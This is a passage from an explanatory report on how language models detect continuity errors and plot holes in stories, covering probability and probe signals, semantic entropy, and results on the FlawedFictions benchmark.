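For whole stories, the evidence for general models is more mixed. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, concludes that their ratings agree well with people's when ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly for individual stories, a weakness UNION shared. In one study the survey covers, models' ratings of psychological depth had an average correlation of 0.51 with people's. In another, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had correlations close to zero with experts'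 judgments of creative writing, though the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

These figures can't be compared with UNION's 0.33 to 0.41, because the stories and the questions were different. They also concern quality, which is more a matter of taste than a fact within a story, such as whether Marta has a husband. The survey reports that Deering and Penn found in 2025 that extra training on human story ratings brought no advantage. It also reports that another group improved a model's agreement with human ratings by 4 to 17 per cent by having it first draw up a graph of which events in a story cause which others.

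Small scorers are still cheaper to run. A model with 5 billion parameters can score every sentence of a novel for very little, and a larger model or a person could then read only the sentences with low scores. This would save work in finding errors like the candle in the soup, but the first stage would miss contradictions like the one about Marta's husband. A general model can also read the earlier sentences, and a user can tell it that dogs talk in this story.

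## Signs of error inside the model: word probabilities and internal states

A language model gives every token a probability, which it calculates from long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. If the first sentence of Marta's story makes the word "husband" improbable in the last one, a detector could treat the low probability as a warning, without a separately trained scorer. Researchers need access to these internal numbers, so they mostly test open models, which anyone can download, rather than the leading commercial ones.

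### Perplexity, entropy and linear probes

Perplexity measures how improbable a stretch of text is according to a model. If its N tokens have probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pₜ)

Suppose a story about a married woman ends with her trying not to "wake her husband", and the model gives those three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. Their perplexity is 1.8, roughly what it would be if the model chose between two equally likely words each time. In Marta's story, the probability of "husband" might fall to 0.01, which would raise the perplexity to 6.3.

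Entropy measures how undecided the model is before the sampling routine draws a token:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy sum covers all the candidate tokens. Two equally likely candidates give an entropy of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. If one candidate has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. Unlike perplexity, which depends on the words that ended up in the text, entropy depends on the alternatives. After "Her eyes were", entropy may be high because any of half a dozen colours would be correct.

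A linear probe looks for errors using the numbers from which a model computes word probabilities. The model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a vector, its hidden state h. The probe calculates w · h + b and reports an error if the result is positive. With w = (1, −2) and b = 0.5, a hidden state of (3, 1) gives 1.5, which counts as an error, and (1, 2) gives −2.5, which doesn't. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers. UNION's final step is similar, but training a probe changes only w and b, not the language model. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about errors, but the model may not use that information when writing.

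### Unlikely and impossible events

The probability a language model gives a sentence is a poor guide to whether the event it describes is possible. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found that models can give a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "explorer". An explorer could conceivably give a car a parking ticket, but "brake" often appears near "car". Under certain conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance at telling sentences about impossible events from sentences about unlikely ones.

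Hidden states separate the two better. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts events into four categories. Its example is chilling a drink, which is probable with ice, improbable with snow, impossible with fire, and inconceivable with yesterday. The impossible events are extreme cases of what this report calls implausible events, and the inconceivable ones are nonsensical combinations, like the two-kilogram waltz.

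To find a direction that separates two categories, Lepori and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differed in category and recorded the hidden state at each sentence's final full stop. They subtracted one hidden state from the other in each pair and averaged the differences over many pairs. They could then classify a new pair by checking which sentence's hidden state lay further along the average direction.

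The researchers built the directions from one set of sentences and tested them on three others, which included "The laptop bought the teacher". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories tested. Results for smaller models were weaker.

Lepori and colleagues also used both signals to predict what share of people would call an event possible. These are some of the predictions from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model:

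| Event | People | Predicted from sentence probability | Predicted from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Staying awake for five days | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Staying awake for five years | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

A method like this might catch the error about Marta's candle. But the sentences had no surrounding story, and their categories were based on what is possible in the real world, so a talking dog would presumably count as impossible even in a story full of talking dogs.

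### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

Testing for contradictions requires whole stories. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2026), de Langis, Öncel and colleagues used 25 pairs of short stories. Psychologists had written 18 of the pairs for experiments on reading, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from Claude. The stories in each pair share an introduction, a target sentence and an ending, and differ only in a passage before the target. In one pair, the target sentence is "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries," and the earlier passage says either that Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years or that she has never worried about her diet.

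The target sentence is identical in both versions, which rules out many simpler explanations. A model can't distinguish the versions by that sentence's wording or by how common cheeseburgers are.

De Langis and colleagues tested six open models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and two small models that write out their reasoning before answering. They measured the perplexity of the target sentence and trained probes on the hidden states at the last token of that sentence and of the story. They also asked the models directly for a coherence rating from 1 to 7 and for a true-or-false verdict. To account for the effect of wording, they combined three phrasings of each question with ten layouts, giving 30 prompts per story.

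In all six models, average perplexity was higher when the target sentence didn't fit. The table shows how accurately each method separated coherent from incoherent versions. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Perplexity of target | Probe at target | Probe at end of story | Answers about coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.667 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.880 | 0.942 | 0.817 | 0.765 |
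| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.689 | 0.800 | 0.683 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.830 | 0.958 | 0.817 | 0.707 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 0.845 | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.517 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.772 | 0.842 | 0.625 | 0.737 |

Llama 3.1 70B was best at telling coherent stories from incoherent ones. It rated coherent stories 6.47 on average and incoherent ones 4.61, which is still above the neutral 4. Qwen2.5 7B's averages were 6.63 for coherent stories and 6.61 for incoherent ones. One of the three phrasings of the question may have blurred the ratings slightly, because it asked about the story's "quality" on a scale from poor to high coherence.

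Reasoning didn't reliably help. Qwen3 8B sometimes flagged problems that weren't there. In one case, it described a character's extra workouts before and after his walks as "a bit odd".

De Langis and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states can reflect an incoherence that does not show up in its answers. But their comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained each one on labelled stories of the same type and applied it at a sentence they already knew to be the critical one. The models answering questions had neither advantage. The perplexity test also depended on knowing the critical sentence. A probe at the end of the story is closer to a usable detector, since nobody has to locate the error first, but it beat direct answers by only 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and did worse than them for two of the small models.

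The drop between the target sentence and the end has two possible explanations. The signal may fade as the model processes later sentences. It may instead remain in the hidden state of the target sentence without being copied forward to the last token, in which case the model can still access it but a probe on the last token misses it.

### Broken settings and broken characters

In 10 of the pairs, the target event conflicts with the setting, such as when the Smiths get caught in a rainstorm on holiday in the desert. In the other 15, a character breaks an established trait. Kim, for example, loves dogs and will pet every one she sees, but then runs away from a dog and hides.

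Perplexity rose more for broken settings, and the probes were generally more accurate on them. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely on general knowledge. A model can learn from many texts that deserts are dry, but it can learn that Kim loves dogs only from this story. If this explanation is right, internal signals will be weakest for errors like the one about Marta's husband, where the conflicting fact exists only in the story.

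The perplexity figures support this less than they seem to. In the psychologists' original 18 pairs, Llama 3.1 70B's average perplexity rose from 6.3 to 11.7 for broken traits and from 16.0 to 31.3 for broken settings. It roughly doubled in both cases, and the absolute rise was much larger for settings mostly because those sentences were harder to predict to begin with. Ratios are the fairer comparison because perplexity is an exponential. The ratio was higher for settings in four of the six models and for traits in the other two. The probe results are better evidence of a difference, but they come from very few stories.

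De Langis and colleagues also say that human readers show no such asymmetry. People in an earlier experiment took an average of 1,968 milliseconds to read the target sentence in stories about settings and 1,914 in stories about traits, an insignificant difference. But these averages don't show whether readers are equally sensitive to errors in both kinds of story. Testing that would require comparing how much longer people spend on the target sentence when it doesn't fit, which De Langis and colleagues didn't do because the experiment had too little data.

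### Surprise or incoherence?

A vegetarian's cheeseburger is both surprising and inconsistent, and the probes may have detected only the surprise. De Langis and colleagues raised this objection when they first released the study in December 2025, but they had no stories that could test it. For the 2026 version, they added stories in which an extra passage explains the odd event. In Mary's story, her friend Joan overheard people at a party discussing a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary, so the cheeseburger no longer contradicts anything.

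In this experiment, the probe for Llama 3.1 70B separated incoherent stories from ordinary coherent ones with an accuracy of 0.92, but from explained stories with an accuracy of only 0.64. The accuracies for Qwen2.5 72B were 0.89 and 0.62, and the four smaller models scored between 0.41 and 0.58 on the explained stories. These scores come from each model's best layer, which tends to inflate them.

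The results suggest that much of the original signal was not about coherence itself, but surprise doesn't fully explain them either. If the probes detected only surprise, and the cheeseburger was still surprising after the explanation, the probes should easily have separated the explained stories from the ordinary ones. Instead, they scored between 0.43 and 0.54, about chance. The explanation may have removed some of the surprise, leaving those stories between the other two groups, or there may have been too few stories for a probe to learn the difference.

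A detector that relies on surprising words would have trouble with good fiction. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 models the openings of professional short stories, many of them from *The New Yorker*, and compared each author's next sentence with one the model wrote. Surprise, measured as average negative log-probability under the model, was typically two to four times as high for the author's words as for the model's. A model naturally assigns high probability to its own choices, but there was also a gap on a measure designed to correct for this.

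More surprising sentences also received slightly higher quality scores from a model trained on experts' preferences. The average correlations were tiny, at 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text, but they would be negative if surprising sentences tended to be bad ones. Flagging surprising sentences may well catch plot twists as well as plot holes.

### Uncertainty in a model's own stories

The sentence about Mary's cheeseburger was written for the model to read. When a model writes its own story, it picks words to which it assigns fairly high probabilities, so its mistakes may not show up as improbable words. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined this with two Qwen3 models. A judge model found contradictions in long stories, and the passages containing errors were then compared with the whole text.

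| Measure | 30B model: whole text | 30B model: errors | 4B model: whole text | 4B model: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1.144 | 1.281 (+12.0%) | 1.073 | 1.280 (+19.2%) |
| Average token probability | 0.690 | 0.652 (−5.4%) | 0.710 | 0.653 (−8.0%) |
| Perplexity | 1.888 | 1.935 (+2.5%) | 1.857 | 1.960 (+5.6%) |

All three measures point to greater uncertainty where the errors are. But perplexity rose only slightly, whereas it roughly doubled for several of the models given the cheeseburger text. The appendix also has two formulas for average perplexity that give different results, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

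Li and colleagues propose using entropy as an early warning, so that the system would stop and check what it has written whenever entropy passes a threshold. But they report only averages, and a difference in averages doesn't show how well a threshold would work, because that depends on how much entropy varies among sound sentences.

Suppose that sentence entropy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 bits, centred on 1.14 bits for sound sentences and 1.28 for errors. A threshold of 1.5 bits would catch 29 per cent of the errors and flag 18 per cent of the sound sentences. In a story of 500 sentences with five errors, the system would catch one or two errors and raise about 91 false alarms. The standard deviation is invented, but any realistic value would make the two curves overlap to some degree. Because errors are so rare, even a modest overlap would produce far more false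 alarms than caught errors.

Using the whole text as the baseline is another weakness. Contradictions tend to involve names, dates, numbers and physical details, which are often hard to predict even when they are right, while the whole text includes many words that are easy to predict, such as the "of" in "in front of". A better test would compare wrong details with correct details of the same kind, such as a character's age where it contradicts earlier chapters and where it matches them.

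### Asking the model again

Other methods look for disagreement between several outputs. SelfCheckGPT (2023) has a model answer the same prompt several times and checks each sentence of the original answer against the extra answers. In one version, an entailment model estimates the probability that each extra answer contradicts the sentence, and the sentence's score is the average of these probabilities. If a sentence says that a bridge opened in 1931 and the probabilities for four extra answers are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, the sentence scores 0.7 and is probably made up.

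Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to meanings instead of tokens. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, describes the procedure:

1. Sample K answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if an entailment model finds that each implies the other.
3. Divide the number of answers in each cluster by K to get its probability, pₖ.
4. Calculate −Σ pₖ log pₖ, and divide by log K to get a score from 0 to 1.

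Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, answering Canberra eight times, in various wordings, and Sydney twice. The semantic entropy is 0.72 bits, or 0.22 after dividing by log2(10), the maximum for ten answers. Answers tend to vary more in meaning when the model has not learned the fact.

This reasoning fails when a story mentions a detail for the first time. In one story that Li and colleagues print, Dorian has blue eyes in paragraph 6, but he and his twin Kael have "matching emerald eyes" in paragraph 17. If a detector resampled paragraph 6 ten times, it might get ten different eye colours. Semantic entropy would be 3.32 bits, the highest possible score for ten samples, even though all ten colours would be acceptable at that point. A different colour is an error only after the story has described his eyes as blue.

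Even factual questions cause this problem if they have several right answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions with a single answer and 539 matching ones that accept any of several, such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. They scored each method by how well it picked out wrong answers to reject, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.589 on the first set to 0.429 on the second, averaged over five models, and all the other methods they tested did worse too. The score for asking models to state their confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

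This happens partly because uncertainty rises with the number of good answers. If N answers are equally good, a model should give each a probability of 1/N, so its uncertainty is log N even when every answer it might give is correct. The effect is probably larger in fiction, because there are far more acceptable names for a character than factions in a civil war. Goloburda and colleagues tested only question answering and acknowledge that uncertainty may behave differently in creative writing.

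Clustering answers by meaning adds to the difficulty because, as *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out, answers can be compatible without meaning the same thing. "Dorian has pale blue eyes" implies "Dorian has blue eyes", but not the reverse, so semantic entropy counts the two descriptions as a disagreement.

Resampling is better suited to details the story has already established. A detector could give a model the story up to paragraph 16 and ask ten times what colour Dorian's eyes are. If nearly all the answers were blue, "emerald" in the next paragraph would stand out. The detector would first have to identify which details in each new sentence the story had already established, and write a question about each.

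It would also take a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that an influential 2024 version of semantic entropy used ten answers per question, and that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, or 90 checks if the entailment model tests each pair in both directions. One question for each sentence of a 500-sentence story would therefore take 5,000 answers and up to 45,000 checks. The paper's own method uses 41 per cent fewer answers on average for the same performance.

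Agreement among sampled answers doesn't guarantee that they are right. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the answers were wrong in nearly half of the cases where they all had the same meaning. If a model misread the earlier paragraphs and all ten sampled answers described Dorian's eyes as emerald, semantic entropy would be zero and the detector would miss the contradiction.

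## Finding plot holes in a finished story

De Langis and colleagues knew which sentence to examine when they measured how improbable Mary's cheeseburger was to a model. Someone checking a finished story doesn't know where the error is, or whether there is one. Ahuja and colleagues built a benchmark called FlawedFictions to test whether language models can find a continuity error under these conditions by reading the story and answering in words.

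The tests covered the leading models of early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All are now several generations old.

### Planting an error

The test needed stories with known errors, so Ahuja and colleagues had language models damage old tales from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. The Norwegian tale about Halvor and the trolls was one of them. In the first part, Halvor's household lays the tables with porridge, fish and sausages before leaving the cottage to the trolls on Christmas Eve. The program then works as follows:

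1. **Split.** GPT-4o divides the story into three acts: the introduction, the main conflict and the resolution.
2. **Extract a fact.** GPT-4o lists the facts that the first act establishes and rates how much each matters to the rest of the plot. The program keeps only facts of moderate importance, because reversing a trivial one changes nothing and reversing a central one ruins the story. In this tale, the chosen fact was evidently that the household left food out for the trolls.
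3. **Rewrite.** GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrites the whole story as if the fact were false. The trolls now look around "puzzled, not finding their usual feast", and a small troll has to bring his own sausage.
4. **Join.** The program puts the original first act in front of the rewritten second and third acts. The tables are now full in one paragraph and empty in another.
5. **Filter.** The program drops the story if the second or third act came back unchanged, or if there were more than five changes. GPT-4o then sees the changed lines and judges five times whether they create an error. It must say yes at least four times.
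6. **Verify.** At least three people read the story and the proposed error, and a majority must accept it.

People checked roughly 300 stories, and about 70 per cent passed, leaving 207. Ahuja and colleagues added 207 unaltered stories, making 414 in total, with an average length of 732 words. They also made a harder set of 200 fairy tales between 1,200 and 4,000 words long, 97 of which have a planted error. The lead author alone verified two-thirds of these longer stories, because paying several people to read each one was too expensive.

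Some of the planted errors are easy to spot. In an Irish tale, the girls who gave the narrator his supper appear in two later scenes, even though he never sees them again after the meal. A sketch of wartime refugees describes morning mist and blooming branches on a late October afternoon. Other planted errors are debatable. One story introduces Sir Launcelot as gentle and quick to rejoice in other knights' fame, but an added line later describes him as aloof and hungry for personal glory. The line describes him "after long years", so a reader could suppose that he had changed.

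### Whether and where

FlawedFictions has two tasks. In the simpler one, the model classifies a story by whether it contains a continuity error. In the other, it also lists the sentences that contain the error and the sentences they contradict. A model earns a point on a flawed story if each list includes at least one correct sentence, and a point on a sound story if it reports no error. The average over all stories is called CEEval-Full, which this report refers to as the location score.

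The altered story about Halvor shows why location matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second model checking its answers, correctly classified the story as having an error. But it marked Halvor's bluff about the bear as the error and missed the empty tables, so it scored zero for location.

The same pair of models also missed a contradiction in a ghost story about Old Man Eckert, a recluse who never speaks of his own affairs. In the altered version, the townspeople discuss personal stories he had shared with them over the years. The models instead flagged another man's footprints in the snow, which led straight to Eckert's house although that man had agreed to meet his friends elsewhere first. The footprints are consistent with the story, which says plainly that he never came to the meeting.

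For comparison, nine undergraduates studying English read 50 of the short stories, with three readers per story. They answered the yes-or-no question correctly 76 per cent of the time and had a location score of 0.68.

### Scores in 2025

The table shows results for some of the models, each with its best-performing prompt if several were tested. "With verifier" means that a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked each reported error. If the second copy rejected the report, the first tried again, up to five attempts in all.

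| Judge | Short stories: accuracy | Short stories: location | Longer stories: accuracy | Longer stories: location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Entailment model | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
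| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |

On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students' accuracy, and with the verifier added it also matched them at locating the plot hole. The human test used only 50 stories, so the students' true scores could easily be several points higher or lower. Most of the other models, including all the open ones, were close to chance at judging whether a story had a plot hole.

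The students' reports were more precise than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (0.84 against 0.73), but the students noticed only 64 per cent of the flawed stories, compared with the model's 83 per cent. The students mostly erred by overlooking a detail, even though these stories are only two or three pages long. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research finding that people have trouble noticing contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, especially when the conflicting passages are far apart.

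The longer stories were much harder for the models. The best location score was 0.53, and always answering "no error" scores 0.51, so the best model got only about four more stories right out of 200. The score also doesn't show how differently the models behaved. The next table therefore separates flawed stories from sound ones. How often each model flagged a sound story was calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

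| Judge, longer stories | Planted errors located | Sound stories flagged | Location score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 3% | 0% | 0.53 |
| o1, medium effort | 12% | 9% | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 30% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 64% | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% | 90% | 0.29 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 6% | 92% | 0.07 |

GPT-4-turbo tied for the top score by hardly ever reporting an error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, located nearly half the planted errors, more than any other model, but it also flagged nine out of ten sound stories. An author who can dismiss false alarms quickly might still prefer it to GPT-4-turbo, but it is no use for sorting stories into sound and flawed.

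More reasoning seldom helped. On the short stories, o1's location score was 0.65 at low effort and 0.64 at high effort. As the average reasoning of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, grew from less than 1,000 tokens to more than 5,000, about five times the length of the stories, its location score fell from 0.52 to 0.47, although its yes-or-no accuracy on whether a story had an error rose from 0.55 to 0.63.

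On the longer stories, o3-mini's location score fell from 0.46 at low reasoning effort to 0.07 at high effort, because it flagged nearly everything. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong suspicion early and kept building on it. A model that keeps looking for an error will eventually find something that resembles one. The clearest exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score on the short stories rose from 0.55 to 0.66 with extended thinking.

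Showing the models two worked examples often made them worse as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.58, again because it began to flag almost every story.

### Comparing sentences in pairs

The lowest location score on the short stories belongs to the entailment model, which compares two sentences at a time. Its 0.04 is far below the 0.50 for always answering "no error". Comparing passages sounds like the right way to find contradictions, but the number of pairs causes trouble. A story of 60 sentences has

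60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs

If the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 1,770 pairs as contradictions, it will report about 18 contradictions in a story that has none. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that it reports none is 0.99¹⁷⁷⁰, or roughly one in 50 million. To leave even half of such stories unflagged, it would have to make no more than one mistake in about 2,550 pairs.

Ahuja and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, that correctly classified 91 per cent of the pairs in a standard test. They ran it on every pair in both orders, which gave it twice as many chances to make a mistake. It flagged all the flawed short stories, but also more than 90 per cent of the sound ones. They took the pair with the highest confidence score as its answer, and this matched the planted error in 2 per cent of the flawed stories.

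A more accurate entailment model would raise fewer false alarms, but it would still flag conflicts that another part of the story resolves. In one fairy tale, a dragon is asleep for a year and then chases a prince, which is not an error because his brothers wake him in between.

Some errors can't be found by comparing sentences two at a time. If a merchant sells his cat in one port and sells it again in the next, the two sales are compatible as long as he got the cat back in between, but the story leaves that out.

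Judge models that read a whole document can make the same kind of mistake. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looks for conflicts in documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Two methods that gave a model the full document together reported 25 conflicts, and a manual check confirmed none of them. The methods often reported a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. Another method, which asked a model directly for inconsistencies among related rules, reported 221, of which three were real, a precision of 1.4 per cent. Having a model verify the reports reduced the false alarms, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

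Comparing fewer passages also helps. For long stories, Li and colleagues have a judge model pick out passages likely to contradict something, then compare only those in pairs. Twelve passages make 66 pairs, so a 1 per cent error rate would produce less than one false report on average.

### How the judges misread stories

Ahuja and colleagues also examined the mistakes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several involved characters who lie, as with Halvor's bluff. In an Indian tale, a shopkeeper offers a poor woman as much food as she can carry, for many days, in exchange for a pearl, but he never keeps his promise. GPT-4o flagged this as a contradiction of his generous offer, although the story describes him as crafty and greedy.

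The judges also miscounted people and years. In another tale, a widow has lost seven sons to an evil spirit and lives with her daughter and a young son. When the boy grows up to be a comfort to her, GPT-4o flagged a contradiction on the grounds that all her sons were dead. In "Sleeping Beauty", a countryman tells the prince that his father told him about the princess about fifty years ago, and that his father had heard about her from the grandfather. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its verifier marked this as conflicting with her hundred-year sleep. But the fifty years only go back to when the father told the countryman, and the grandfather could have heard the story decades earlier.

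Other mistakes came from reading a rule too strictly. In one story, Turkey Buzzard is fetching feathers for the other birds and promises not to try on any suit more than once. He tries on several suits, once each, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported that he had broken his promise.

Models also misjudged genre, as with Kulloo, the talking dog who returns from the dead. The students rarely made these mistakes, so a person could quickly dismiss many of a model's false alarms. The model could also point out details the person had missed.

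The verifier raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's precision on the short stories from 0.73 to 0.81 but lowered its recall from 0.83 to 0.63. It also missed the misreadings of Halvor, Eckert and "Sleeping Beauty". The verifier was the same model with a different prompt, so it presumably made many of the same errors.

### Flags on untouched stories

FlawedFictions treats the unaltered stories as free of plot holes, though some may have them. When a model flagged one of these stories, Ahuja and colleagues asked people whether the reported error was real. A majority accepted 8 of the 37 reports they checked from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4 of 17 from o3-mini, 3 of 37 from GPT-4o, and 2 of 54 from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers removed the stories with confirmed errors before calculating the final scores.

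These readers therefore judged at least three-quarters of every model's reports to be false alarms. The remaining stories may still contain errors that no model reported, since nobody searched them from scratch. If a newer model finds such an error, the benchmark will count its correct report as a mistake, a problem that will matter more as models improve.

Unaltered texts of other kinds can contain many more real errors. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2026) used a model to look for inconsistencies in 50 research papers and judged 136 of its 196 reports (69 per cent) to be real errors that the papers' authors had missed. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the old tales was 22 per cent. A stronger model may account for some of the gap. Research papers also contain many numbers and definitions that must match exactly, whereas a folk tale leaves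 a lot unsaid and readers willingly fill it in.

### Summaries and modern retellings

Ahuja and colleagues then used their best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier, on model-written stories. They had several models summarize 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each and retell the 207 original short stories in a modern setting, so that the results could be compared with human-written stories.

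| Text | Share flagged: originals | Share flagged: best model | Share flagged: worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.31 | 0.45 (GPT-4o) | higher than 0.45 |
| Modern retellings | 0.14 | 0.27 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.53 (GPT-4o-mini) |

Many errors in the summaries came from leaving something out. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, omitted the brothers who wake the dragon, so the dragon chases the prince when it should be asleep for a year. GPT-4o-mini had a merchant sell the same cat three times, for 100, 200 and 300 dollars, but left out that the cat returns to the ship after every sale.

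Retellings went wrong when a model moved an event to a new setting without adjusting what depended on it. In the Grimms' tale of the widowed vixen, a cat tells Mrs Fox that a suitor with nine tails is at the door. In GPT-4o-mini's retelling, the tails become a nine-tailed keychain that catches Mrs Fox's eye, though she is upstairs behind a closed door and can't see it.

These errors differ from the planted ones. FlawedFictions changes sentences so that they contradict the first act, and a detector can find the conflict by comparing a later sentence with an earlier one. When a summary leaves out a necessary event, the detector has to notice that something is missing. A detector that scores well on FlawedFictions may not be able to do this, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly could in some cases.

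The judge's explanations also need checking. It correctly flagged that one summary never introduces Countess Helga, who escapes to Scotland at the end. But its explanation quoted a line about "the two women" that isn't in the summary, and said that a dying man names her, which he doesn't.

The flags on human stories make it harder to say how many of the model-written ones are flawed. A 14 per cent rate for the originals is about what the judge's false alarms alone would produce, since it flagged about 15 per cent of the sound stories in the main test. If all the originals are sound, and the judge performs on retellings as it did in that test, then

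share with errors = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

With a recall of 0.63 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14, an estimated (0.27 − 0.14) / (0.63 − 0.14) = 27 per cent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's retellings are flawed, and 80 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. The estimates are rough because errors in retellings may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. But they show that false alarms alone can't explain the increase, unless the judge raises more of them for modern settings or model-written prose.

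The comparison probably understates the problem for summaries. The judge raises more false alarms on longer texts, and the original fairy tales were presumably much longer than 1,000 words. It flagged 30 per cent of the sound stories in the longer test set, almost exactly the rate for these originals. It should flag only about 15 per cent of sound texts as short as the summaries, so their 45 per cent rate is closer to a threefold increase than to the 50 per cent increase in the raw figures.

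### Training a small model

The next published scores on the benchmark came from models trained for the task. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, December 2025) used the short stories to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model answers each question many times, and training makes rewarded kinds of answers more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct yes or no and 0 for a wrong one.

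They also tested their own method for shortening the reasoning, LiteReason, which lets the model replace some of its reasoning sentences with a few vectors. A small added network produces these vectors and feeds them back into the model. In some runs, they also reduced the reward for long answers.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 57% | 400 |
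| Reinforcement learning | 89% | 115 |
| LiteReason | 87% | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning with length penalty | 92% | 17 |
| LiteReason with length penalty | 94% | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025), untrained | 33% | 1,710 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65% | 1,079 |
| LiteReason | 57% | 995 |

The best model's accuracy of 94 per cent is far above the 76 per cent that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the English students scored. But it was tested on only 62 stories, a random 15 per cent of the 414, and got 58 right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 97 per cent. Qwen3-4B's 33 per cent is well below chance for a yes-or-no question. Its answers averaged 1,710 tokens and the limit was 2,048, so it may often have reached the limit before giving a verdict.

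The very short answers raise a more serious doubt. Six tokens leave room for little more than the verdict, so the best model decides almost as soon as it has read the story. Hidden states do contain some information about contradictions, so the model may have learned to notice them as it reads. But it may also have learned to recognize GPT-4-turbo's writing, because GPT-4-turbo wrote sentences in every flawed story in the benchmark and in none of the sound ones. Some of those sentences stand out in old tales. The Launcelot story, for example, calls the knight's role in escorting Guenevere "a testament to his unmatched skills". A classifier could do well by looking for phrases like that without understanding the plot.

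Ahuja and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem and made two alternative sets of sound stories. One uses the complete rewritten versions from the third step, in which the changed fact is false from beginning to end. For the other, GPT-4o resolved the error in each flawed story by adding an explanation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well on the rewritten stories as on the main test, so they were probably not relying on style. But neither model had trained on the benchmark, whereas Qwen2.5-7B trained on almost 300 labelled stories and could have learned any stylistic difference from them. Testing the trained model on the rewritten stories would show whether it did.

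Both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on the stories with added explanations. De Langis and colleagues' probes similarly had trouble telling an incoherent story from one that explains its odd event. The GPT-4o and Claude result is weaker evidence, because nobody checked whether the explanations GPT-4o wrote resolved the errors.

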